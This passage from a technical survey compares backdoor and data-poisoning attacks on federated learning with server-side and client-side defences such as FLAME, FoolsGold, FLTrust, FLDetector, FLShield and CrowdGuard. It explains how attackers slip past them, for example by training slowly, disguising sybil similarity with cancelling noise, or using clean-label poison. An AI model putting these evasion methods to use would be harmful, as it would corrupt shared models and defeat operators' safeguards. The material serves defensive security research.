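| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
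| DnC | 2.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| FLAME | 85.5% | 79.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Sentinel | 92.7% | 79.5% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Mean of the nine | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

On the speech task, the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time against FLAME, which groups similar updates and discards the outliers. It succeeded 1.5% of the time against FLTrust, which compares each update with one trained on trusted data, and 0.5% against Krum. On the face task, the attack succeeded more often against FLTrust than against FLAME. A defender who tested the rules on only one of these tasks could have picked the wrong rule for the other.

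Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates closest to their neighbours, was the only rule that kept the attack's success rate below 30% on all four tasks. Some of its 28% on text may be ordinary error, because the paper gives no rate for a model trained without an attack, and a weak rival attack also scored about 27% under plain averaging. Text seems easy to attack in general, since BadNets, an old backdoor attack with a fixed trigger, averaged 76% on it.

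CACTUS also needs many malicious nodes. When one node in ten was malicious instead of three, its mean success on speech across nine rules was 1.1%, so success cannot have exceeded 10% under any of them, including plain averaging. Yang and colleagues report complete success with the same share of malicious clients, but their attack only had to change the answer for a single image and had up to 800 rounds. CACTUS had 20 rounds to change the answer for every word with a cough. Its success on speech also fell to 34% with 20 nodes and 6% with 50, although the malicious share stayed at 30%.

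In a further test, the malicious nodes limited their updates to roughly the size of clean ones. The attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 34% under Krum but fell to 0.7% or less under every other rule. This suggests that Krum had been rejecting the malicious updates because they were too large, though the attack needed large updates to work under plain averaging. An attacker who does not know which rule the honest nodes use therefore can't choose the right size in advance.

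### Whether uneven data helps the attacker

Uneven data makes malicious updates harder to tell from honest ones, but it also affects whether the attack works. When Feng and Stiller tested this on speech with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.1, the attack's mean success rate fell from 51.2% to 11.3%, and accuracy on clean speech fell from 96.3% to 64.7%.

Severe skew therefore weakened the attack, but the federation had also stopped learning well. Few operators would deploy a model that gets a third of ordinary words wrong, so the test provides little evidence about a federation that copes with its skew. The average also doesn't show how results varied across the nine rules. It could mean about 11% under each, or 95% under one and almost nothing under the others. Part of the fall probably occurred because a malicious node needs its own recordings of "stop" and may have very few under severe skew.

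In *Curse or Redemption?*, Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021) found a similar decline for backdoors with false labels. They varied the number of classes each client held in tests on handwritten characters, tweets and CIFAR-10. Half of the clients in each round were malicious, and half of the examples in their training batches carried the trigger. As the skew increased, the attacks' median success rate fell and the results became less predictable. The researchers suggest that a client with skewed data overfits to its own classes and that the exaggerated features of those classes drown out the trigger.

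But an attacker could recover much of the loss by concentrating the poison in the last batches of local training, or by giving the malicious clients a mix of classes close to that of the whole federation. The first method requires control of the client's training.

#### An attack designed for uneven data

*A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents CollaPois, an attack designed to benefit from differences between clients' data. The attacker pools the data of all the malicious clients, adds a trigger and false labels, and trains one backdoored model in advance. The malicious clients then do no training on their own data. In each round they send an update that points from the current global model towards the backdoored one. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of coordinated backdoors, therefore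 classes CollaPois as an attack on updates rather than on local data.

The idea is that honest clients with different data pull the model in different directions and partly cancel each other out, while the malicious clients all pull the same way. Lai and colleagues express this as a minimum share of malicious clients. Let $|C|$ be the number of malicious clients and $|N|$ the number of all clients. Let $\mu$ be the average angle, in radians, between an honest update and the combined malicious one, and $\sigma$ the spread of that angle. Each malicious client multiplies its update by a random number between $a$ and $b$. For the global model to move towards the backdoored one in a single round, even if the honest updates pull against it, the attacker needs

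$$\frac{|C|}{|N|}\ \ge\ \frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the honest updates counteract the attack less and the attacker needs fewer clients. With the paper's values of 0.9 and 1 for $a$ and $b$, and no spread, the formula gives 32% of clients at 60 degrees but only 2.6% at 80 degrees. The second figure is too low because the proof replaces the cosine of the angle with an approximation that reaches zero at 81 degrees instead of 90. With the true cosine, the attacker would need about 15% at 80 degrees. Greater scatter still helps the attacker, but much less than the formula suggests.

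In the experiments the advantage was small. With 1% of clients malicious, average attack success rose from 79.9% at an alpha of 100 (almost no skew) to 80.0% at 1 and 83.3% at 0.01 (extreme skew). With MetaFed, a method that gives each client its own version of the model, success fell slightly as skew increased. Ordinary data poisoning does not gain this advantage, because malicious clients that train on different data produce differing updates, just as honest ones do.

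Skew may help CollaPois more by hiding its malicious updates. The attackers adjust their updates to match the angles and sizes of clean ones, and statistical tests found no significant difference between the two. A standard outlier test would have rejected a malicious update only 3.5% of the time. The attack's success rate reached 89% against a defence that adds noise to updates and 92% against one that limits their size. Krum and a rule that adjusts the learning rate reduced the success rate but also lowered accuracy on clean data, by 25 and 62 percentage points on average.

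Average success rates also hide large differences between honest clients. On handwritten characters, the backdoor worked 98% of the time on the worst-affected 1% of clients and 32% of the time on the least-affected half. The worst-affected clients were those whose mix of classes most resembled the attacker's pooled data. A server that checked only a few clients could easily miss the worst-affected ones.

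Other backdoor results suggest that an adaptive attacker can succeed even when clients' data are skewed. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) reports success of at least 98% on CIFAR-10 at alphas of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. *DOPA* (2025) exploits the differences between clients and reports 70% to 100% success in most settings with a single malicious client.

#### Poison that lowers overall accuracy

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) reaches a much more reassuring conclusion. Bi, Li and colleagues trained federated models to recognise spam text messages and malicious Android apps, then poisoned the data by swapping labels, so that spam was marked "not spam". They considered it realistic for an attacker to poison up to 5% of clients. Swapping every label on that many clients lowered accuracy by at most 0.14 percentage points. When they repeated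 the test with label skew, at alphas from 0.5 to 10, accuracy changed by between −1.3 and +1.1 points, with no trend.

This is good evidence that a few clients with false labels cannot ruin such a model. It does not cover targeted attacks, which Bi and colleagues left for future work. They measured overall accuracy, which a targeted attack would hardly change.

Bi and colleagues also tested attackers who manipulate updates directly, and the effect of skew depended on the task. With 30% of clients malicious, one such attack lowered the malware detector's accuracy by 31 percentage points at an alpha of 0.5 but by less than 1 point at an alpha of 10. On spam, the same attack did more damage when the data was more even (6.5 points, compared with 3.7 when it was more skewed).

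The studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they gave the attacker different powers and different goals.

| Study | Poison | What the attacker controls | Malicious clients | Effect of skew on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Stiller | Correct labels, trigger | Data and training | 30% | Success fell from 51.2% to 11.3% |
| Zawad and colleagues | False labels, trigger | Data and training | 50% per round | Success fell and varied more |
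| Lai and colleagues | False labels, trigger | Updates | 1% | Success rose from 79.9% to 83.3% |
| Bi and colleagues | False labels, no trigger | Data only | 5% | None visible in overall accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | Correct labels, one target | Data and training | 10% | Not tested |

The success rates in different rows are not comparable, partly because the number of attackers differs so much. In 875 paired training runs, Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers raised backdoor success by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. The share of malicious clients can also be a poor guide to an attack's success. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) tested attackers who could only poison data, in a federation of ten uneven clients, and found that success depended on how much poisoned data reached the average rather than how many clients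 were malicious.

None of these studies tested targeted clean-label poison on uneven data, where the result may depend heavily on which client is malicious. For example, an attacker might want the model to classify one particular dog as a cat, with cat, dog and horse images split among three clients as in the earlier table, at an alpha of 0.1. An attacker at client C would have only two cat images to alter, and C's small dataset gives it only 6% of the weight in the average. Client A has 981 of the 1,000 cat images and 64% of the weight, so an attacker there would supply nearly everything the model learns about cats. The other clients would have only 19 clean cat images to counteract the poison. If experimenters chose the malicious client at random, average success could fall as skew increased even while an attack from client A became more dangerous.

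## FLAME, FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLDetector: judging clients by their updates

A server can check whether client A is poisoning the cat class only by examining A's updates, which would look unusual even without poison because no other client has so many cats. FLAME, FoolsGold, FLTrust and FLDetector are well-known ways of judging clients by their updates. FLAME compares a client's update with the other clients' models, FoolsGold with the directions of other clients' updates, FLTrust with an update trained on trusted data, and FLDetector with a prediction from the client's own past updates. The papers that introduced these methods report tests on false labels and manipulated updates, not on clean-label poison. All four methods need to see each client's update separately, so they can't be used with ordinary secure aggregation.

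### How small the signal is

Suppose a client takes one gradient step on all its data, and a share $r$ of that data is poisoned. Its gradient is a weighted average of the clean examples' gradient and the poisoned examples' gradient:

$$g=(1-r)\,g_{\text{clean}}+r\,g_{\text{poison}}=g_{\text{clean}}+r\,(g_{\text{poison}}-g_{\text{clean}}).$$

The poison therefore moves the gradient by $r$ times the gap between the clean and poison gradients. If a parameter has a clean gradient of 2 and a poison gradient of 5, poisoning 1% of the data changes the client's gradient to 2.03. If another honest client's gradient for that parameter is −1, the two clients differ by 3 without the poison, and the poison adds 0.03, a hundredth of that difference.

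Poison may be even harder to detect by measuring distances. In a network with millions of parameters, two unrelated directions are usually almost at right angles. If the poison shifts an update at right angles to the difference between two clients, the distance between them grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The table uses the example's assumption that the gap between poisoned and clean gradients is as large as the gap between two honest clients.

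| Share of data poisoned | Shift, relative to the honest difference | Increase in distance to another honest client |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 11.8% |
| 100% | 1 | 41.4% |

Label skew makes poison harder to detect because it increases the differences between honest clients' gradients. If the data were even and those gradients lay ten times closer together, 1% of poison would shift a client's gradient by a tenth of the ordinary difference instead of a hundredth. Watching a client for many rounds averages out the random effects of small batches, but not skew. A client with mostly cat images has them in every round, so its difference from the others builds up as steadily as the effect of the poison.

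The poison's gradient can also be much larger than a clean example's. Suppose a model gives a frog photo a 95% probability of being a frog and 5% of being an airplane. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the gradient for each class's score is the predicted probability minus the label. Its size is 0.05 if the photo is labelled correctly and 0.95 if it is labelled "airplane". The mislabelled photo's gradient is 19 times as large, so such photos can affect the scores as much when they make up 1% of the data as ordinary photos do when they make up 19%.

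A correctly labelled photo produces only a small gradient if the model already recognises it. A feature-collision poison is also correctly labelled, but in the first round, before the network has learned from it, its gradient may be as large as a mislabelled photo's.

Several local passes also change the ratio if the gradients change during training. The model soon fits the client's clean examples, so their gradients shrink, while the poisoned examples keep moving the model until it has learned them too. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) note in *FLAME* that many local passes, like a high poisoned data rate, turn a backdoored model further away from the honest ones. But long local training also lets honest clients with skewed data drift further apart, so the poison may be no easier to detect.

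### Krum

Krum is older and simpler than the four detectors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) designed it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for distributed training in which up to $f$ of $n$ machines may send anything. The server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that the chosen update points, on average, roughly the right way if $2f+2<n$ and the honest gradients lie close enough together. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\rho$ the typical distance of an honest gradient from it. The condition is

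$$\eta(n,f)\,\rho<\lVert g\rVert ,$$

where $\eta$ grows with the number of machines and attackers. For ten clients, their formula gives an $\eta$ of about 4.8 with one attacker and 9.1 with three. Honest gradients must then lie within about a fifth or a ninth of the true gradient's length. As *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out, this gets harder to satisfy as training converges, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero.

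The proof treats honest gradients as independent draws from one distribution, each correct on average. This assumption fails under label skew. Blanchard and colleagues suggest larger batches to reduce the spread, but these only reduce random variation from sampling. A client that has only cats will still push the model towards cats, even if it uses all its data. Their paper lists biased distribution of data among the machines as a possible cause of failure, so an honest client with unusual data could count as one of the $f$ faulty machines.

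Krum also loses accuracy when nobody attacks. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, where about half of each client's images came from one class. Accuracy was 84% with plain averaging and 46% with Krum. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) found that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their data differed a lot and the attackers' updates resembled one another.

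### FLAME

FLAME combines a filter with two measures that limit whatever gets past it. In each round the server does the following.

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of client models $W_i$ and $W_j$. The distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles:

$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}.$$

2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups points in dense regions and leaves the others as outliers. The smallest cluster allowed is just over half of the clients, so there can be only one. The server rejects every model outside it.
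3. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the global model and takes the median $S$ of these distances, with the rejected clients included. It shortens any admitted update that is longer than $S$ to that length.
4. It averages the admitted models with equal weights, because a client could lie about the size of its dataset. Then it adds random noise with a standard deviation proportional to $S$.

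The filter depends on the honest majority forming one dense group, and it isn't meant to catch every malicious client. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues accept that an attacker can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to distinguish from honest ones, but they argue that such a model has less effect, so a little noise will remove the backdoor.

The filter keeps the noise low enough to preserve accuracy. In a test on network traffic from smart devices, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor only when it was strong enough to cut accuracy to 54%. After filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%.

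In the main tests on Reddit posts, device traffic and CIFAR-10 images, FLAME cut the success rate of a backdoor designed to evade detection to zero, from between 82% and 100%. Accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points lower than without an attack. The Reddit posts and device traffic were split naturally among clients, while the clients' CIFAR-10 images were drawn at random. The image backdoors used false labels.

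Two further tests show how much of this success comes from detection. In the first, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its device-traffic data so that the malicious models spread out and closed the gap to the honest ones. The filter caught none of them, and the published rates imply that it admitted only about 40 of the 120 honest clients. Adding the defence's other steps to the filter cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%.

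In the other test, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues varied the label skew on CIFAR-10. The filter identified the poisoned models when skew was low but not when it was very high. The backdoor still failed at every level of skew, so clipping and noise must have stopped it when the filter didn't. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. These results come from a single round near the end of training, so they don't show what happens when an attacker gets past the filter round after round.

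### A slower attacker

Li and Dai, in *BackdoorIndicator* (2024), tested FLAME against an attacker who takes part repeatedly. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with a Dirichlet alpha of 0.2, which skews the clients' data severely, and used ten clients per round. One malicious client added a small pixel pattern to images and gave them a false label. Honest clients trained with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.05. Li and Dai changed only the attacker's learning rate.

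| Attacker's learning rate | Attack success rate | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 13.0% | 100% | 33.6% |
| 0.04 | 90.8% | 38.8% | 40.1% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 1.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.01 | 83.0% | 0% | 44.2% |

The filter always caught an attacker whose learning rate was slightly higher than the honest clients', but never caught one whose rate was a fifth of theirs. At the lowest learning rate, the backdoor still worked 83% of the time, which contradicts the argument that whatever the filter misses is harmless.

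If one of the ten clients in a round is malicious, FLAME rejected about four clients per round in all four rows. Flagging 44.2% of the nine honest clients means rejecting about four, and at a learning rate of 0.055, FLAME rejected the attacker and about three honest clients. Four is the most that FLAME can reject from ten if it finds a cluster, because the cluster must contain at least six. The honest models, spread out by the skew, seem never to have formed a larger group.

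A server that rejected four of the ten clients at random would catch the attacker 40% of the time. FLAME caught the attacker 38.8% of the time at a learning rate of 0.04, which is no better than chance, and it did far worse at the two lower learning rates.

The reason may be geometric. FLAME's formula compares whole models, each of which is the global model plus a comparatively short update. If the updates are at right angles to the global model and to one another, the cosine distance between two models is proportional to the sum of their updates' squared lengths. The sum is 2 for two honest updates of length 1. An attacker who trains at a fifth of the speed has an update of length about 0.2, so the sum with an honest update is 1.04. The attacker's model is then closer to every honest model than any two honest models are to each other, which puts it in the middle of the cluster.

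The geometry alone implies that an attacker at 0.04 would also escape every time, but FLAME caught some of its updates. Mislabelled images probably produced longer updates than the honest data did, which would explain why.

A clean-label attacker may not need to train slowly. By the calculation above, a client with 1% of its data poisoned sends almost the same update as it would without the poison. FLAME would presumably reject that update about as often as one from an honest client with the same data. FLAME also keeps no record from one round to the next, so the client could try again the next time the server chose it. Li and Dai conclude that comparing parameters is not enough, and propose planting a test task in the model instead.

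### FoolsGold

FoolsGold looks for clients that are too alike, whereas other detectors look for clients that differ too much from the rest. Fung and colleagues designed it to counter an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils. Since the sybils all push the model toward the same error, their updates should keep pointing in the same direction, while updates from honest clients with their own data should point in different directions.

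The server adds up each client's updates over time into a history $H_i$ and computes the cosine similarity between every pair of histories. It uses only the parameters of the model's output layer and can give more weight to those that most affect the predictions. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, so if $v_j$ is larger than $v_i$, the server multiplies the similarity between them by $v_i/v_j$ when it judges client $i$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. The server then gives each client a weight:

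$$\alpha_i=1-\max_j cs_{ij},\qquad \alpha_i\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_i}{\max_k\alpha_k},\qquad \alpha_i\leftarrow\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right).$$

Here $cs_{ij}$ is the similarity after pardoning, and $\kappa$, usually 1, controls how sharply the weights separate. The server clips the result to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the client's update by it. Suppose six clients form three pairs, and each client's closest match is its partner, so pardoning changes nothing.

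| Pair | Similarity | One minus similarity | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sybils | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Two heart hospitals | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two unrelated clinics | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

The sybils lose all their influence. The heart hospitals have done nothing wrong but lose half of theirs, because their patients are similar.

In Fung and colleagues' main tests, each honest client held all the examples of one class, the most extreme label skew possible. The attackers used false labels, such as labelling images of the digit 1 as "7". FoolsGold worked even with 990 sybils and only ten honest clients. When the researchers mixed the classes more evenly across clients, attacks by five sybils succeeded less than 1% of the time.

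Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues found FoolsGold less reliable when clients' data were similar. It completely stopped a backdoor on Reddit posts, which differ from user to user, but the backdoor worked every time on CIFAR-10 images divided randomly among clients.

FoolsGold thus benefits from severe label skew among honest clients, but not among attackers. Fung and colleagues' sybils all drew on similar poisoned data. If the malicious clients are instead existing participants with different mixes of classes, their updates also differ. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason FoolsGold fails under label skew.

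With little poison, the attackers hardly resemble one another at all. Suppose two malicious clients have clean gradients at right angles and share the same poison gradient, also at right angles to both and of the same length. The cosine similarity between their updates is

$$\frac{r^2}{(1-r)^2+r^2}.$$

This is 0.5 at a poisoned data rate of 50%, about 0.06 at 20% and about 0.0001 at 1%. The two heart hospitals would look far more suspicious.

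FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, which has no partner to resemble. In one test, on network intrusion data, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum, although they had found Multi-Krum unsuitable for uneven data. They also describe how two sybils can disguise their resemblance. One adds random noise to its update and the other subtracts the same noise, so the updates look different but their sum is unchanged.

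### FLTrust

FLTrust gives the server its own reference for judging clients' updates. The operator collects a small, clean set of examples, usually 100, and the server trains on them in every round, as a client would. Google, for example, has asked employees to type on Gboard to produce such data.

Let $g_0$ be the server's update and $g_i$ a client's. The client's trust score is the cosine similarity between them, or zero if that is negative:

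$$TS_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g_i\cdot g_0}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right).$$

The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i .$$

An attacker can't gain influence by increasing the magnitude of its update, and the server ignores any update that points away from the server's own update. The scores determine how much weight each client's update gets, so the server needs a separate cut-off to identify malicious clients.

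Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of clients malicious. In one attack, the malicious clients trained on images with a trigger and a false label, then multiplied their updates by the total number of clients. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked every time with plain averaging and 2% of the time with FLTrust. FLTrust's highest rate on any dataset was 3%. In a variant of FLTrust without the rescaling, the same attack made a model for handwritten digits misclassify 94% of test images. Much of FLTrust's protection against this attack therefore came from rescaling, which offers no protection against an attacker who sends updates of normal length.

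Four of the six datasets had moderate label skew and one had a natural split by user. But every client took part in every round and made only one training step before sending its update, so honest clients' models had little chance to diverge. The proof that FLTrust can tolerate any number of malicious clients requires every client's data, and the server's, to come from one distribution.

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of unbalanced server examples by drawing a growing share of them from a single class and measuring the CIFAR-10 model's error rate. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a model that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time.

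| Share of the server's examples from one class | No attack | False labels | Attack designed to defeat FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 24% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At 80% the model learned nothing even without an attack. The server presumably judged honest clients by a standard most of them couldn't meet.

The same mismatch can arise when the server's examples are perfectly balanced but the clients' data are skewed. Ye and colleagues attribute FLTrust's poor results on uneven data partly to the distance between the server's data and that of honest clients. Suppose clients A, B and C from the earlier table send updates whose cosine similarities to the server's update are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. FLTrust gives no weight to B, an honest client with many dogs and no horses. A gets five sixths of the total weight, compared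 with 64% under plain averaging.

If A is the attacker, its trust score is unlikely to expose it. Suppose 1% of A's data is poisoned, and the gradient from that data is perpendicular to both A's clean gradient and the server's update. A's similarity to the server's update then falls only from 0.5 to 0.49997. The server's balanced sample of 100 images is unlikely to contain the attacker's one target, so the server's update need not oppose the poison.

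### FLDetector

FLDetector compares each client with its own past. *FLDetector* (2022) builds on the fact that a client's gradient shouldn't change arbitrarily between rounds. If the client's data stays the same, its gradient changes only because the global model has moved, and the curvature of the client's loss determines by how much. The server predicts client $i$'s next gradient as

$$\hat g_i^{\,t}=g_i^{\,t-1}+\hat H^t\,(w_t-w_{t-1}),$$

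where $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$. The Hessian $H$ is a table of curvatures with one entry for every pair of parameters. A network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries, so the server uses a standard shortcut, L-BFGS, which estimates the product in the formula from recent changes in the model and the gradients.

FLDetector gives each client a suspicion score, which is the average rescaled distance between its predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. If the scores fall into separate groups, the server removes the clients in the group with the higher scores. Because FLDetector needs several rounds of history, it can't detect malicious clients at the start of training.

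The original tests used manipulated updates, with 28% of clients malicious and moderate label skew. Detection became less accurate once the skew was high enough, and the supporting theorem assumes that clients' data is evenly distributed.

FLDetector is weak when clients' data differ because the server uses one Hessian for all of them. Suppose a parameter of the global model moves by 0.5 and the shared estimate of curvature is 2. If a client last reported a gradient of 3, the server expects it to report 4 now. But an honest client with unusual data may have a curvature of 5, in which case it reports 5.5 and looks suspicious. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) calls the shared Hessian inadequate for highly uneven data for this reason. It adds that averaging over past rounds makes it hard to recognise a client that has just turned malicious. *FedRecover*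 (2022) used predicted updates to repair a poisoned model, and found that with one Hessian for all clients the repaired model could be little better than guessing.

In tests by other researchers, reported in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients, which the paper attributes to uneven data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that existing detectors often flag honest clients, especially when some attackers want to lower accuracy and others want to cause a particular error.

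Clean-label poison poses a more basic difficulty, because the prediction formula works for any fixed dataset, poisoned or not. A client that trains faithfully on poisoned data sends the true gradient of that data, and this gradient changes as predictably as any other client's. *FLDetector* defines a malicious client as one that does not send its true gradient, so a car that has photographed a doctored road sign does not count as malicious.

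If an attacker switches from clean to poisoned data partway through training, the prediction fails in only one round. The error in that round is $r$ times the gap between the poisoned and clean gradients, and averaging over ten rounds reduces it to a tenth.

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a detector that estimates a separate Hessian for each client. This should avoid flagging honest clients whose curvature differs from the average. But the detector would also fit a Hessian to a client whose data was poisoned from the start, and predict that client's updates just as well.

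## CrowdGuard, FLShield and BackdoorIndicator: judging clients by testing their models

A defender can run each client's model on real examples and check its outputs, rather than comparing updates as lists of numbers. This may expose an attacker that FLAME would miss, because two models with nearly the same parameters can produce different outputs. The server usually has no suitable examples, so CrowdGuard and FLShield have clients test one another's models. In BackdoorIndicator, the server tests the models itself, using images unrelated to the clients' data.

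### Clients that check one another

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, proposed an early version of client cross-checking. The server averages the round's updates in small random groups, which produces several sub-models. It sends each sub-model to a few randomly chosen clients who did not contribute to it. These evaluators run it on their own data and report, class by class, only whether it does well or badly, since a malicious evaluator could inflate a numerical score. If $r$ of the $e$ evaluators object, the server multiplies the sub-model's weight by

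$$c=\max\!\left(0,\ v\left[1-\frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right]\right),\qquad r\ge 1,$$

where $v$ is usually 0.5. With three evaluators, one objection halves the weight and a second reduces it to zero. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the chance that all three evaluators of a poisoned sub-model are malicious is below one in a thousand.

Random assignment relies on evenly spread data, because only then can any client judge any class. For uneven data, Zhao and colleagues had each client tell the server which classes it had enough examples of, for example more than 100 car images, and judge sub-models only on those classes. They simulated uneven data by giving each client two blocks of data, each from a single class.

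Matching by class works only if several clients hold each class. In the earlier three-client example at an alpha of 0.1, client A has nearly all the cat images. If A is malicious and poisons them, no other client has enough cat images to check A's model.

The method also depends on the attack damaging ordinary accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested it against attackers who used false labels and multiplied their updates to overpower the average. They argue that a large multiplier lowers accuracy, which evaluators notice, while a small one makes the attack fail. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) found otherwise in *CrowdGuard*. They ran the method on severely skewed CIFAR-10 data against a backdoor with false labels, and the backdoor worked every time.

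### Honest models that fail the test

Under label skew, an honest model can also do badly on a validator's data. Client B, for example, has mostly dogs and no horses. After several passes over this data, its model may call many horses dogs. If client A tests that model on horses, A will find the same error that a malicious client would cause by labelling horses "dog". In the extreme case where every honest client holds a single class, Ye and colleagues see no clear distinction between honest and malicious behaviour, because both kinds of client give all their data one label.

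Counting errors class by class prevents the validator's largest class from dominating the result, but B's model still fails on horses. A defender has to either make B's model less specialised before testing it, as FLShield does, or judge it against other models that are equally specialised, as CrowdGuard does.

### FLShield

*FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) replaces accuracy with loss, which also reflects changes in a model's confidence. For a single image, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Suppose the global model gives a dog photo an 80% probability of being a dog and a client's model gives it 60%. Both answer "dog", so accuracy is the same, but the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.51. In a test with swapped labels on CIFAR-10, 26% of the malicious models passed the accuracy check and none passed the loss check.

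Each round works as follows.

1. The server blends every update with others that point in a similar direction. The client's own update makes up 25% of the blend. A version for larger federations groups similar updates into clusters and averages each cluster.
2. Validators, who are clients themselves, run each blended model $E$ and the previous global model $G$ on their own data. For each class $c$ they report the average improvement in loss:

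$$\ell_c=\operatorname{mean}_{\,y=c}\big[L(G;x,y)-L(E;x,y)\big].$$

3. The server estimates the values for any classes a validator lacks, discards reports that look like outliers, and averages the rest.
4. It scores each blended model by its worst class and keeps the best half.
5. It takes the original updates behind those models, shortens any that are too long, and averages them.

Blending is meant to offset the specialisation that label skew causes. Suppose B's own model worsens the loss on horses by 0.5, and the updates blended with it improve that loss by 0.1. If losses mixed in the same proportions as parameters, which is only roughly true, the blend would score 0.25 × (−0.5) + 0.75 × 0.1 = −0.05. Kabir and colleagues found that the defence failed when validators tested clients' models without blending them.

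A lone attacker may benefit too, because its update is blended only with honest ones. If its poison worsens the loss on dogs by 0.2 and the other updates improve it by 0.1, the blend scores +0.025 on dogs. If dogs are its worst class, the attacker ranks above honest client B. When there are many attackers, their similar updates end up in the same blends, so their effect on the loss remains visible.

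Kabir and colleagues usually made 40% of clients malicious, and all their data poisoning used false labels. On CIFAR-10, with data apparently spread evenly across clients, a backdoor worked 66% of the time with plain averaging and less than 2% of the time with FLShield. On loan records split by US state, FLShield cut the success rate of a label-swapping attack from 52% to less than 3%. They also tested label swapping on skewed clothing images, where FLShield did about as well as a server that knew exactly which clients to remove. FLShield still protected the model when they varied the malicious share from 10% to 45%.

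In one of the skewed tests, half of each client's images came from a single class. Validators specialising in different classes still gave almost the same reports. The average distance between two reports was 0.0126 when the validators specialised in the same class and 0.0128 when they specialised in different ones. But every client in that test also had images from the other classes, so the agreement is weak evidence of how clients who lack a class altogether would report.

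The server must be honest, and malicious clients must be in the minority. The server also has to filter the reports, because malicious validators can lie. Without that filter, falsified reports reduced the true positive rate from 100% to 10%.

Keeping only the best half rejects many honest clients when attackers are rare. With one malicious client among 100, the individual version of FLShield rejects 50 clients, at least 49 of them honest, so its false positive rate is at least 49% even if it ranks every model perfectly. An attacker whose model looks like any other also gets through about half the time.

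### CrowdGuard

A backdoored model can give normal answers on ordinary images while processing them differently inside. CrowdGuard therefore compares the outputs of every layer, called activations, not just the final answers. In each round, every participating client does the following.

1. It receives the other clients' models and runs them, its own model and the global model on its own data.
2. For each image and layer, it measures how far each client model's activations lie from the global model's. It uses two distances, one sensitive to direction and one to overall displacement.
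3. It divides each distance by the corresponding distance for its own model, which it assumes to be clean. If the ratio is $q$, the score is $(q-1)^2$, with a minus sign when $q$ is below 1. It averages these scores within each class.
4. It compresses each model's scores into one number and tests whether the numbers above the median are distributed like those below it. If they aren't, it splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats the test until nothing stands out.
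5. It sends the server a vote on every model. The server clusters the votes, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common set of votes in the larger one.

Squaring makes large differences stand out. A model gets a score of 0.01 if its activations have moved 10% further than those of the validator's own model, and 0.25 if they have moved 50% further.

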